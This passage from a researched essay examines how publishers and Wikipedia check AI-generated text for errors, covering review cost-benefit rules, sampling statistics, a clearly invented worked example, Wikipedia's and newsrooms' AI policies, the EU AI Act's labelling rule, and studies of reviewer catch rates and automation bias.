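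However, the newspaper figures come from published stories, which at least two editors have traditionally reviewed at American papers. An unchecked draft that matched them would therefore be as accurate as human writing after review. Reviewing that draft could still be worthwhile, because it might improve the draft further. Maier told Poynter (2012) that journalists can't treat inaccuracy as inevitable just because it is common.

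Reiter thinks that people may hold machines to a higher standard, as they already do with self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Machines can also publish far more, which is a practical argument for a higher standard. If Ferrara's percentages are shares of stories, AP's staff published about 21 flawed earnings stories a quarter out of 300, while the software at full volume would publish about 44 out of 4,400. The software's error rate would be far lower, but it would publish about twice as many flawed stories. Readers would also get about 4,000 more error-free stories, many of them about companies that AP had stopped covering.

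Both standards depend on counting errors, and a plain count gives a misspelled street name the same weight as a wrong drug dose. In Nature's comparison, Wikipedia had about a third more errors than Britannica but the same number of serious ones. Even errors of the same size can differ in importance. In an example from Thomson and colleagues, a basketball player has nine rebounds, and reporting ten may be worse than reporting eight because ten can count towards a "double-double", a recognised mark of an all-round performance.

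Small errors still matter, partly because they affect trust. In Maier's data, people found a story less credible when it had more factual errors (a correlation of −0.449) and when the errors were more severe (−0.463). So it makes sense to give small errors a small weight rather than none.

Weighting errors by harm seems better than setting one limit for everything, since it lets a publisher treat a match report and a medical explainer differently. Somebody has to estimate the harm, and the estimate is often little more than a guess. But a single limit also involves a guess about harm, because it counts every error as equally bad.

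### When a review is worth its cost

A publisher can turn these estimates into a rule. A review pays for itself when

error probability × catch rate × loss > cost of the review

The loss should include harm to readers and to people named in the article, as well as the publisher's costs. If an article may contain several errors, the expected number of errors replaces the probability of an error, and the loss is the average loss per error. The losses in the two cases below are invented.

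A local website publishes a 300-word report on an amateur basketball game. The report contains 50 claims with a 1 per cent error rate, so it has 0.5 errors on average. A typical error costs 10 dollars in annoyance and correction time. A review that catches 80 per cent of errors therefore saves an average of 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 dollars. Thomson and Reiter paid each annotator 8 dollars for a story of about this length, assuming the work would take 25 minutes. At that price, the review costs twice what it saves. The website would do better to publish the report unchecked and correct any errors that readers point out, even though about 40 per cent of such reports would contain at least one error.

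A health website publishes an explainer on painkiller doses for children. The explainer has a 0.5 per cent chance of giving a dangerous dose, and the expected loss if it does is 100,000 dollars. A pharmacist charges 200 dollars for a review and would catch 80 per cent of such errors. The review saves an expected 0.005 × 0.8 × 100,000 = 400 dollars, twice its cost. The explainer therefore needs checking and the basketball report does not, even though the expected number of errors is a hundred times lower in the explainer.

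So no single error rate makes it safe to publish everything unchecked. A review stops being worthwhile when the error probability falls below

cost of the review / (catch rate × loss)

which is 0.25 per cent for the health website. For the basketball report, the expected number of errors is already below the break-even point of 1.

The publisher can also reduce the time that checking takes. If the pharmacist checks only the doses and skips the history of the drug, the review may take a quarter of the time and still prevent most of the harm. AP was similarly selective. As of 2015, its staff always added reporting to stories on 80 companies and reviewed those on another 220, but it published most of the others unread.

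Publishing first and correcting later lowers the loss from errors only if the corrections appear. Slate describes a study by Maier in which newspapers corrected fewer than 2 per cent of the stories found to contain errors. Of the people quoted, 130 said they had asked for a correction, but only four corrections resulted.

### How many clean articles it takes

To use the rule, a publisher has to know the error probability, and a short run of error-free articles is weak evidence that it is low. If 1 per cent of a system's articles contain an error, 50 articles in a row will still be error-free about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50). For 300 articles, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, so someone who checks 300 randomly chosen articles and finds no errors can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the system's articles contain an error.

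For low rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives roughly the number of clean articles needed. A single flawed article raises the number considerably:

| Article error rate to show, with 95% confidence | Articles needed if none has an error | Articles needed if one has an error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Good systems can easily fail this test. A system with a true article error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would produce at least one flawed article in a sample of 300 nearly four times out of five. The publisher would then have to check more articles or keep reviewing everything.

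The calculation also assumes that the checkers find every flawed article. If they notice only 80 per cent of them, they must check about 375 articles and find no flaws to support the conclusion that under 1 per cent are flawed. Checking 300 claims instead of 300 articles proves much less, because even if just under 1 per cent of claims are wrong, more than 60 per cent of 100-claim articles could contain an error.

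Thomson and Reiter's method cost about 30 dollars per short report in payments and fees, so checking 300 reports that way would cost about 9,000 dollars and also take up the researchers' time. The health website would need to check about 1,200 explainers and find no dangerous doses to show that fewer than 0.25 per cent of its explainers contain one. At 200 dollars each, the pharmacist's checks would cost 240,000 dollars.

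The publisher has to sample the same kind of article it intends to release unchecked, generated by the same system. Finding no errors in three hundred match reports is not evidence that medical explainers are accurate, and the publisher has to draw a new sample whenever the model changes.

Spot checks can continue after the publisher stops reviewing everything. Stray suggests that newsrooms regularly check a random sample of their published stories, such as 60 out of 1,000 a month, and estimates that this would measure the share with errors to within about 10 percentage points. A sample this size would reveal a fall from 50 to 35 per cent over a year, but it is far too imprecise to distinguish 1 per cent from 3.

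Spot checks can also be slow to reveal a sudden rise in errors. Suppose a publisher checks one article in 20, and a model update raises the article error rate from 1 to 10 per cent. On average, about 200 articles will go out before a checker finds a flawed one, and about 20 of them will contain errors. One flawed article could also have turned up at the old rate, so the publisher would need to check more articles to tell whether the rate had changed.

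## How editors check a generated draft before release

*The Chicago Guide to Fact-Checking* (Borel, 2016) tells magazine fact-checkers to mark every fact in a story, confirm each one from the best source they can find, and cross it off as they go. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, written by volunteers who remove bad AI text from the encyclopedia, adds the rule that a claim citing an invented reference should be removed along with the citation. The steps below follow this practice and bring in the expert, whose time costs the most, only after the draft's other problems have been fixed.

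Suppose a program wrote this paragraph about Edna Thorley, the invented town clerk, and cited one source for each sentence: the council's minutes for 1951, its housing report for 1961, an obituary, and a local newspaper's account of a dinner.

> Edna Thorley became town clerk in 1951, the first woman in the county to hold such a post. Over the next ten years the council's stock of houses grew from 400 to 620, a rise of 35 per cent, thanks to her drive. She retired in 1977 after 28 years as clerk. "I never lost a single file," she told guests at her farewell dinner.

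### The steps, applied to one paragraph

The checker first lists the claims. The sentence about houses makes four: there were 400 at the start, there were 620 ten years later, the rise was 35 per cent, and Thorley's drive caused it. The whole paragraph makes ten. Listing them keeps the checker from accepting a doubtful claim just because it shares a sentence with a sound one, and reveals any claim that has no source.

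Next, the checker opens every source, looks for a passage that supports each claim, and copies it next to the claim. The minutes confirm that the council appointed Thorley in 1951, but they don't mention other women in the county, so the claim about the county fails verification. The checker looks for another source, finds none, and cuts the claim. This step also catches invented sources. If the checker reads the surrounding text and notes the passage's date, they can also catch dropped qualifiers and some outdated facts. Claims with a matching passage, including the 28 years in the obituary, pass for now.

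Quotations need a separate check of the exact words. The newspaper reported that Thorley "assured guests that no file had gone astray in her time" at a dinner, so the direct quotation in the draft is the program's wording. Thorley is dead and nobody recorded the dinner, so the editor turns the quotation into reported speech. If there were a recording, the checker would compare the quotation with it word by word. If there were no recording but the speaker were alive, the checker would telephone. Many magazine checkers ask speakers about the facts in a quotation without reading it to them, because people like to improve on what they said.

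The checker then redoes the arithmetic. The housing stock grew by 220, from 400 to 620, which is an increase of 55 per cent. The program seems to have divided 220 by 620 instead of 400, which gives 35 per cent. The housing report gives both totals but no percentage, so reading it was not enough to check the figure. At this step, the checker also verifies units, ages, currency conversions and whether each figure measures what the sentence claims.

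The checker then reads the draft only for contradictions. The draft gives Thorley 28 years of service, but 1951 to 1977 is 26 years. Both the starting date and the length of service had passed the earlier check because each appears in its source. The checker goes back to the minutes and finds that Thorley had been deputy clerk since 1949. The obituary's total of 28 includes those two years. This reading has to follow the corrections because a correction can conflict with an old figure elsewhere, such as in a headline or caption.

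A subject expert then judges the claims that the checker can't settle by looking things up. A historian of local government would question "thanks to her drive". The totals are right, but elected councillors decided how many houses to build, and councils all over Britain were building in the 1950s with government subsidies. The historian also remembers that a public inquiry in 1964, which none of the four sources mentions, criticised Thorley's office over a sale of council land. The historian could be misremembering, so the inquiry goes into the article only after the checker has found its report.

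Finally, the editor records who approved which version of the text and when, and keeps the list of claims with their supporting passages. These records let the editor spot any changes made after the check and answer complaints quickly.

The paragraph now reads:

> Edna Thorley became town clerk in 1951, after two years as deputy. Over the next ten years the council's stock of houses grew from 400 to 620, a rise of 55 per cent. In 1964 a public inquiry criticised her office over a sale of council land. She retired in 1977 after 26 years as clerk. At her farewell dinner she told guests that no file had gone astray in her time.

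The editor had to change or remove five of the ten claims, and the original was if anything the better read.

### Wiki Education's rule for flagged text

Wiki Education has made the second of these steps a condition of publication. After reviewing 178 flagged articles, it began running its participants' edits through the detection software Pangram as they made them. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove the text and ask the contributor to confirm each claim by quoting the source paragraph it summarises. The text may return if the contributor can do this. Otherwise, Wiki Education asks them not to restore it.

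Wiki Education uses flags from the AI detector Pangram because flagged text is much more likely to fail verification. Staff and instructors do not treat a flag as proof that a machine wrote the text. Wiki Education found that Pangram sometimes wrongly flagged bibliographies and outlines, and that a few students had copied an AI-written passage from an existing Wikipedia article to improve it.

The rule moves the work of searching the sources from the reviewer to the contributor. A contributor who worked from the source should be able to find the paragraph quickly, while one who never opened it will have to read it. The reviewer then only has to compare the paragraph with a sentence. A quoted paragraph doesn't show that the source is right or that the article covers what it should, so in late 2025 the organisation also relied on university instructors. It allowed text back if the instructor,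 as an expert on the subject, could vouch for its accuracy and find the facts in the cited sources. Many instructors who tried this concluded that chatbots couldn't write verifiable text for Wikipedia.

Fewer participants now seem to add generated text. In autumn 2025, 5 per cent of the 6,357 new editors in the programmes triggered an alert in a live article, compared with the roughly 25 per cent that the earlier trend had suggested. In the student programme, the share of content that Pangram flags has fallen from its peak in spring 2025 to just above 10 per cent. That share is higher partly because it includes drafts and exercises, where most flags occur. Some students may have become better at disguising generated text, and Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to tell how much Pangram misses.

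Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, still saw the same weakness in September 2026. The organization's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes a panel where Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that tying a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told the panel that every flagged text in his courses had failed verification in some way. This is one teacher's experience with text that software had already flagged, so it doesn't give a failure rate for generated articles in general.

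### Whether checking takes longer than writing

Wiki Education concluded that verifying a generated article takes "far more time" than researching and writing an article. This is the opinion of staff who know how to write for Wikipedia, but they didn't time either method.

Suppose, for illustration, that an article makes 40 cited claims based on ten sources, and each source takes half an hour to read. Someone starting from scratch would spend five hours reading and perhaps three writing. Someone checking a generated draft would spend the same five hours reading, plus perhaps ten minutes on each claim that fails, to find another source or rewrite the sentence.

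| Claims that fail, out of 40 | Time to check and repair | Time to research and write |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 h 40 min | 8 h |
| 13 | 7 h 10 min | 8 h |
| 18 | 8 h | 8 h |
| 36 | 11 h | 8 h |

In most of the articles that Wiki Education reviewed, nearly every cited sentence failed verification, as in the last row. The best deep research system in the December 2025 comparison with Wikipedia's Good Articles was closer to the second row, with about a third of its cited statements unsupported. At that rate, checking its articles would save less than an hour, not counting the time needed to find what they omit. The judgement therefore fits the articles it was based on, but it should hold less well as citations improve. A publisher can test it by timing both methods on a few articles.

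### English Wikipedia's rules

Wiki Education can ask for source passages because it knows its participants and pays staff to follow up. English Wikipedia depends on volunteers, and almost anyone can add text to it. In under a year, its editors went from deleting the most obviously generated articles to banning generated text almost entirely.

Wikipedia editors normally have to agree to delete an article in a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. In August 2025 they let administrators skip the discussion for some AI-generated pages. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, one ground is a leftover chatbot phrase, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Another is a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or is unrelated to the subject, such as beetle research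 in an article on computer science.

Wikipedia's speedy deletion rule for generated pages relies on signs that nobody read the page before posting it, and its title refers to pages "without human review". The rule doesn't cover a page if the person posting it deletes the chatbot's greeting and leaves in some relevant-looking sources. Most of the flagged articles at Wiki Education were like this, and their sources were real. Wikipedia's information page on large language models accordingly says the grounds for speedy deletion are technical and seldom apply.

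On 24 November 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a short guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), against using language models to generate new articles from scratch. According to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, the guideline did not cover generated additions to existing articles, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder. On 20 March 2026, they replaced it with a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite any article content. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*.

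The stated reason is that generated text often breaks Wikipedia's core policies. These require that readers can check every statement against a published source, that articles stay neutral, and that editors add no conclusions of their own. The information page also lists the risk of copying copyrighted text. It cites an informal understanding among volunteers that each will put enough work into a contribution that others don't have to clean it up. Generated text violates this understanding because editors need hours to check what takes minutes to generate. By early 2026, reports about generated text were overwhelming the volunteers who handle complaints, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

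Ellia Lebleu, who proposed the ban and co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, was also worried about programs that edit by themselves. In early March a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair.

### Two exceptions and a burden of proof

Editors may still use a language model to correct their own writing and to translate. The exception for correcting one's own writing originally covered "refinements", according to Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models. A later version, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), narrows this to "basic copyedits". The editor must review the suggestions, and the model must not add content of its own. According to the information page, basic copyediting means fixing spelling, punctuation and formatting, and occasionally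 making a small change, such as splitting an overlong sentence. Any real rephrasing counts as rewriting, which is banned.

The guideline's stated reason for such a narrow limit is that a model asked to polish a sentence may change its meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports it. For example, a model asked to smooth the corrected Thorley paragraph might turn "after two years as deputy. Over the next ten years" into "after two years as deputy, and in the decade that followed she expanded". The historian's objection would then apply again, to text an editor has already approved. Other publishers face the same risk, so a draft that goes through a model after the check needs checking again.

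The second exception lets editors use an LLM to translate articles from Wikipedia's other language editions. They may keep the raw translation in their own workspace or in a draft while they work on it. Under Wikipedia's page on LLM-assisted translation, they must immediately tag the translation as needing review by someone skilled in both languages.

Editors can still ask a chatbot for an outline, a critique or a list of places where an article contradicts itself under the ban. Wiki Education similarly advises against using chatbots to draft, but found them useful for identifying sources and gaps.

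The largest practical change is that whoever wants to keep or restore a generated passage has to show that it meets the policies. If it is certain or nearly certain that a model wrote the passage, other editors may remove it without identifying a false or unsupported statement. Under Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, once the community has established that someone has a history of using AI, other editors may also undo a series of that person's additions without reviewing each one. An editor who wants to restore a removed passage may have to check that the sources are reliable and support it, decide whether it belongs in the article, and rewrite it for tone and copyright.

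### Objections to the ban

David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the ban isn't strict enough. Others doubt that anyone can enforce it. Critics of German Wikipedia's own sweeping ban, passed in February 2026, argued that it was hard to enforce because software can't reliably detect generated text, The Decoder reports. English Wikipedia's guideline partly reflects this problem. Because some people naturally write like a language model, style alone isn't enough to justify sanctions, and editors should also consider whether the text meets the content policies. In disputed cases, editors therefore still have to check the sources, which is the slow work the ban was supposed to spare them. The ban probably helps more in easy cases, where the contributor admits using a chatbot or has left traces of one. Since September 2026, the site's editing software has also warned people who paste in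 text containing hidden data from a major chatbot.

Another objection is that the ban is based on where text came from. A contributor could generate an article, carry out every step of the check, correct every fault, and still break the rule. Under Wiki Education's procedure, the same contributor could get flagged text back into Wikipedia by quoting the source passages. The two rules are compatible only because a flag does not establish who wrote the text. If the contributor admitted that a chatbot had written it, quoting the passages would satisfy Wiki Education's test but apparently not the ban.

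The stricter rule seems defensible for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, because other volunteers can't tell whether a stranger carried out the check without repeating it. A publisher that employs its checkers and keeps their records doesn't have this problem, so Wikipedia's experience is a weaker argument for a ban there.

Accuracy is not the only motive. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that people write the content, and IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the aim as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". That reason would remain even if models became more accurate. Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, does base his case on errors. Kitson's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026) reports that he said in June 2026 that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem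 is still "very, very bad".

### Four warnings for translators

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes errors that other editors found in these translations. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, a French noble house, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but when an editor named Lebleu looked up the page, it didn't mention the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid picking out bad cases, and found swapped sources and unsourced sentences there too. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs whose sources were unrelated to their content.

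A translated draft takes its facts and citations from the original article, but these still need checking against the sources. A translator who compares only the two articles can check whether the meaning is the same, but not whether the sources support it. The translation will then repeat any error in the original, along with its citation.

Editors decided against banning OKA's work. Under the rule they adopted, an OKA translator who correctly receives four warnings for failed verification within six months faces a block without further warning if another case is found. Other editors may then presume that the translator's work is faulty and delete it, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

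The rule penalizes a fault that anyone can demonstrate by opening a source, so nobody has to prove that a machine was involved. But it is lenient for translators who produce many articles. An OKA job advertisement expected 5 to 20 articles a week for up to 40 hours' work, at 397 dollars a month. That is 130 to 520 articles over six months, and a translator would lose the right to edit only after other volunteers had caught five failures among them. At 20 articles a week, a translator would have at most two hours for each, which is too little to read many sources.

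Jonathan Zimmermann, OKA's founder, told 404 Media that the organisation pays translators by the hour and sets no fixed quota. He said that translators must check their text against the cited sources, and that some of the worst cases came from people who produced unusually many articles for the time they spent. OKA has since added a second model that compares each translation with the original, which Zimmermann described as a complement to manual review. He would prefer the same rule on failed verification to apply to everyone, regardless of who employs them, which seems reasonable.

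### What newsrooms allow

News organisations' policies differ mainly in how much they leave to the writer. The Associated Press let its template software publish earnings stories without anyone reading them first, but it was much stricter about language models. In August 2023 it told staff to treat anything from a generative tool as "unvetted source material" and not to use such tools to create publishable content. Business Insider's journalists, by contrast, may use ChatGPT for a first draft, provided that they make the final work their own, according to guidelines that the media newsletter Status reported in September 2025.

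The Wall Street Journal now lets its opinion authors use AI to help them write, without requiring them to tell readers, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*. An opinion author presumably knows what they want to argue and can tell whether a draft argues it. But the facts in an opinion piece need the same check as those in a news story, and readers who don't know a model helped have no particular reason to look for invented quotations.

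The AP's wording comes closest to the procedure above. A reporter has to confirm an unvetted source's quotation elsewhere before using it, and that check would have stopped the false remark that the New York Times attributed to Pierre Poilievre. A rule like Business Insider's can be as safe if the reporter gave the model their own notes and interviews, because they can recognise a wrong name or a twisted quotation and check it against the recording. If the model also found the material, the reporter has to open every source, which the instruction to "make it your own" doesn't require.

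### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, review also affects whether a publisher has to label a text. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers text published to inform the public "on matters of public interest". If an AI system generated or manipulated the text, whoever used the system has to disclose this. The duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Businesses that break this rule can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

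Apart from an exception for law enforcement, a publisher can leave generated text unlabelled only if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper whose editor checks a generated draft and takes responsibility for it can publish it without a label. A website that posts generated news automatically must label it, even if the site names a responsible editor, because nobody reviewed the text.

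A system like the one behind the AP's earnings stories falls somewhere in between. A publisher that used a language model and read only some of its articles might argue that setting the rules and sampling the output amounts to editorial control. The Act doesn't define either term, so it's unclear whether this argument would succeed. It would be stronger for match results that a program checks against a table than for free-form articles.

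Under the Act's timetable, Article 50 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Act to give developers more time to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate. It did not propose changing the date for Article 50(4).

The Commission has also worked on a voluntary code of practice for labelling. Under a first draft, from December 2025, publishers relying on the exemption would have recorded who held editorial responsibility, how they arranged reviews, and when they approved the final version. This record is similar to the last step of the check, but it lacks the list of claims and passages that would show an outsider what the reviewer did. An editor who spent ten minutes reading the first Thorley paragraph for style could truthfully complete such a record and publish the paragraph unlabelled, with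 all five errors.

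## How often human reviewers miss errors, and why

A record that an editor approved a text doesn't show how many errors that editor would normally catch. The most careful recent test of this is *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, March 2026), in which specialists checked generated research reports in their own fields.

### Specialists working alone

The researchers recruited doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student had published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the area they would be checking. Each wrote six research questions, which three deep research systems answered with long reports. The student then picked one report from each system, choosing those they felt most confident checking.

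The researchers took about 40 claims from each report that seemed important or likely to be wrong. They hid among these some claims they already knew to be true or false. They made the false ones by altering real sentences from the reports to imitate mistakes that systems that generate such reports had made in a pilot study, such as citing the wrong work, swapping cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The true ones were narrow statements, such as a single statistic, that both a program and a person had confirmed in the cited source. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

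They judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8 per cent, and they had reported high confidence in their answers.

That score is hard to interpret on its own because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false, so anyone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84 per cent. The specialists gave 56 wrong answers. Only 23 claims were true, so at most 23 of those answers were rejections of true claims, and at least 33 were approvals of false ones. The specialists therefore caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 planted errors, or 53 to 72.5 per cent.

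The annotators who found 94 per cent of the errors planted in basketball stories had a much easier job than Huang and colleagues' specialists. The right answer was usually in a table of statistics, while the specialists had to find it in the research literature, often by combining several papers, and a single hard claim could take hours. In the pilot study, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and then got worse. People who specialised in one branch of language model research were slower and made more mistakes on a neighbouring branch. A second annotator from slightly outside the field often deferred to the first, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

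It's hard to say whether ordinary checkers would do better or worse. The claims were unusually difficult, which lowers the catch rate, but errors were also unusually common, which raises it. The specialists eventually judged 27 per cent of the claims to be unsupported, leaving out the planted ones. With those included, about two in five of the claims they read were faulty. People are more likely to miss things they rarely find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. If reading works anything like searching luggage, a checker reading an article with one wrong claim in fifty is closer to the second situation.

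### Specialists settling disputes

Huang and colleagues then had a program check the same claims and asked the specialists to review each one where it disagreed with the recorded label. The specialists compared the program's evidence with the case for the existing label, and changed the label if the program's case was stronger. They didn't know how good the program was, but the researchers had told them that both they and the program had made mistakes. The researchers ran three rounds, each with a better program.

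| Round | Task | Claims needing an expert | Share of expert time | Hidden claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge every claim alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 2 | Settle disputes with a program | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 3 | Settle disputes with a better program | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 4 | Settle disputes with the best program | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The improvement in the second round came from the hidden claims on which the specialist and the program had disagreed. There were 63 of these, and the specialist's second ruling was right on 51. The program had been right on 40 of the 63, and the specialist switched to its answer on 32 of those. The specialist had been right on the other 23 and kept the right answer on 19. Both had been wrong on another 16 claims, and the specialist corrected none of them.

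So these specialists were good at weighing two pieces of conflicting evidence but much worse at noticing, unprompted, that a sentence needed checking. An editor who asks an expert whether a whole draft looks right is giving them the harder task. It would be better to send specific doubts, each with the relevant passages. The expert doesn't have to settle every one. When the researchers recalculated the results as if specialists had ruled on a random three-quarters of the disputes in each round, final accuracy was 89.5 per cent, barely below the figure when they ruled on all of them.

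Part of the gain may come from looking twice, because no group of specialists took a second look without a program. The method also does not catch errors that both the checker and the program accept, and these are likely to be the most plausible ones.

### Reading ease and belief

Good prose may make a reviewer less suspicious. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often. The usual explanation is that people mistake the ease of taking something in for a sign that it is familiar, and therefore true.

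Wording has a similar effect. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people rated unfamiliar sayings as more accurate when they rhymed than when a synonym removed the rhyme. The difference disappeared when people were told to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content. This is mildly encouraging because an editor can give a checker the same instruction, but the study used single sentences, and nobody has shown that a warning keeps working through a 4,000-word draft.

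Reviewers also can't count on recognising generated text and reading it more warily. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked untrained people whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time. The participants did no better than chance. Brief training raised accuracy to 55 per cent at most, and the gain wasn't reliable across the three kinds of text. GPT-3 is now old, and later models write better.

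People seem to edit generated prose differently from human prose. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which authors edited scientific abstracts, some written by people and some by a language model. They rated the generated abstracts as more readable (73 points against 68) and on average changed them less, but authors with doctorates changed them substantially more. Frequent use of AI made no significant difference. The experiment measured how much authors changed, not whether they removed errors, and a heavy edit can leave every false claim in place. The results suggest that experience of academic writing, unlike experience with chatbots, makes people more critical of generated text.

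### Relying on a tool that is usually right

People watch a tool less closely as it gets better. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers ran a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When watching the gauges was their only task, volunteers caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. An editor who is also cutting for length, writing a headline and answering messages is more like the volunteers with several tasks.

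Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 per cent and 46 per cent correctly.

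Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared people who checked claims by reading a chatbot's explanations with people who read search passages. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the explanations were quicker to use. But people tended to follow an explanation even when it was wrong. Huang and colleagues' specialists resisted bad advice much better, on 19 of 23 claims. They knew the subject, had already committed to an answer, and had been warned that the program made mistakes. An editor can recreate at least the last two conditions by warning checkers that the software makes mistakes and having them write down a verdict before seeing its conclusion.

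There is less evidence from newsrooms. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) followed student and professional journalists who used AI to turn articles into short news videos. An editor logged the faults in what they submitted. When an AI-drafted script still contained something false after a journalist had edited it, the editor attributed the error to the AI, but the journalist had also missed it. The study concludes that people over-rely on the drafts and need training in how to criticise them. Like the experiment on abstracts, it gives no catch rate, because nobody counted the errors that the journalists removed. Huang and colleagues' figure remains the clearest one for people checking generated text, but it comes from research reports, not news.

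### A book about truth with 26 faulty quotations

*The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book on how AI affects what people believe, came out in May 2026 with a foreword by the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. A week after the book went on sale, the New York Times published *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. In the sections it reviewed, the newspaper had found more than half a dozen quotations that were invented or credited to the wrong source.

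| Person quoted | What was wrong | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, a technology journalist | She never said it | Asking her |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist | Two quotations don't appear in the book cited | Searching the book |
| Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor | The words are real, but she said them in a radio interview, not in the book cited | Searching the book |
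| Lee McIntyre, who studies the philosophy of science | The first half is genuine and the second isn't | Comparing it word for word with the source |

Barrett could tell from their content that the quotations attributed to her were false. One describes how people integrate "emotional and social signals", but in her view no such signals exist, only signals that the brain interprets as emotional or social. An editor without her training would have no reason to question that phrase. McIntyre said that the ideas in the quotations he was shown agreed with his work. Even a reader who knew his views well could have missed the error, as with the false Poilievre quotation.

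In October, Rosenbaum (2026) described the editing of his book in *I wrote The Future of Truth*. The book has more than 400 citations and went through five editorial rounds, with over 4,000 tracked changes in 15 months. Editors and proofreaders questioned the sources throughout, and they caught web addresses that led nowhere, false identification numbers for papers, and quotations without a source. Rosenbaum later found 26 faulty quotations and wrote, "Some of the errors that read cleanly survived."

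He has an interest in showing that the editing was thorough, and nobody outside the project seems to have confirmed the five rounds or the 26. But the pattern agrees with what Wiki Education found in student articles, where invented sources were rare and real sources that didn't contain the claim were very common. His total is consistent with the newspaper's lower count, which covered only parts of the book, but it is much higher than the "handful" he admitted to in May.

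His explanation, that the AI "fixed" quotations it could improve, is less convincing. It would account for McIntyre's half-genuine quotation, but it fits Swisher's and Barrett's less well, since neither recognised an original behind the words. Those look more like inventions from the start. If he is right about even a few, though, a quotation could have been correct in the second round and false by the fourth, and an editor who had checked it once would have had no reason to check it again.

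The 4,000 changes are weaker evidence of checking than they seem, because editors mark what reads badly and have no reason to mark an invented quotation that reads well. One person who only looked up each quotation would probably have caught more of the 26 in a single pass than another round of ordinary editing would have. We can't tell how good the five rounds were overall from the surviving errors alone, because a catch rate also depends on how many errors the editors removed.

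### CNET's fact-checked explainers

In late 2022 the technology site CNET began publishing personal finance explainers drafted by an in-house program, and told readers that its editors had reviewed and fact-checked them. In January 2023, after another site, Futurism, pointed out serious mistakes in an article on compound interest, CNET reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41, as The Verge reported in *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI-written stories* (2023).

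One mistake in the compound interest article shows how a reviewer can check a number and still miss the error. The article said that someone who put 10,000 dollars into an account paying 3 per cent a year would earn 10,300 dollars in the first year. A reviewer who multiplies 10,000 by 1.03 gets 10,300 and may accept the sentence. But 10,300 dollars is the balance at the end of the year, and the saver would earn only 300 dollars.

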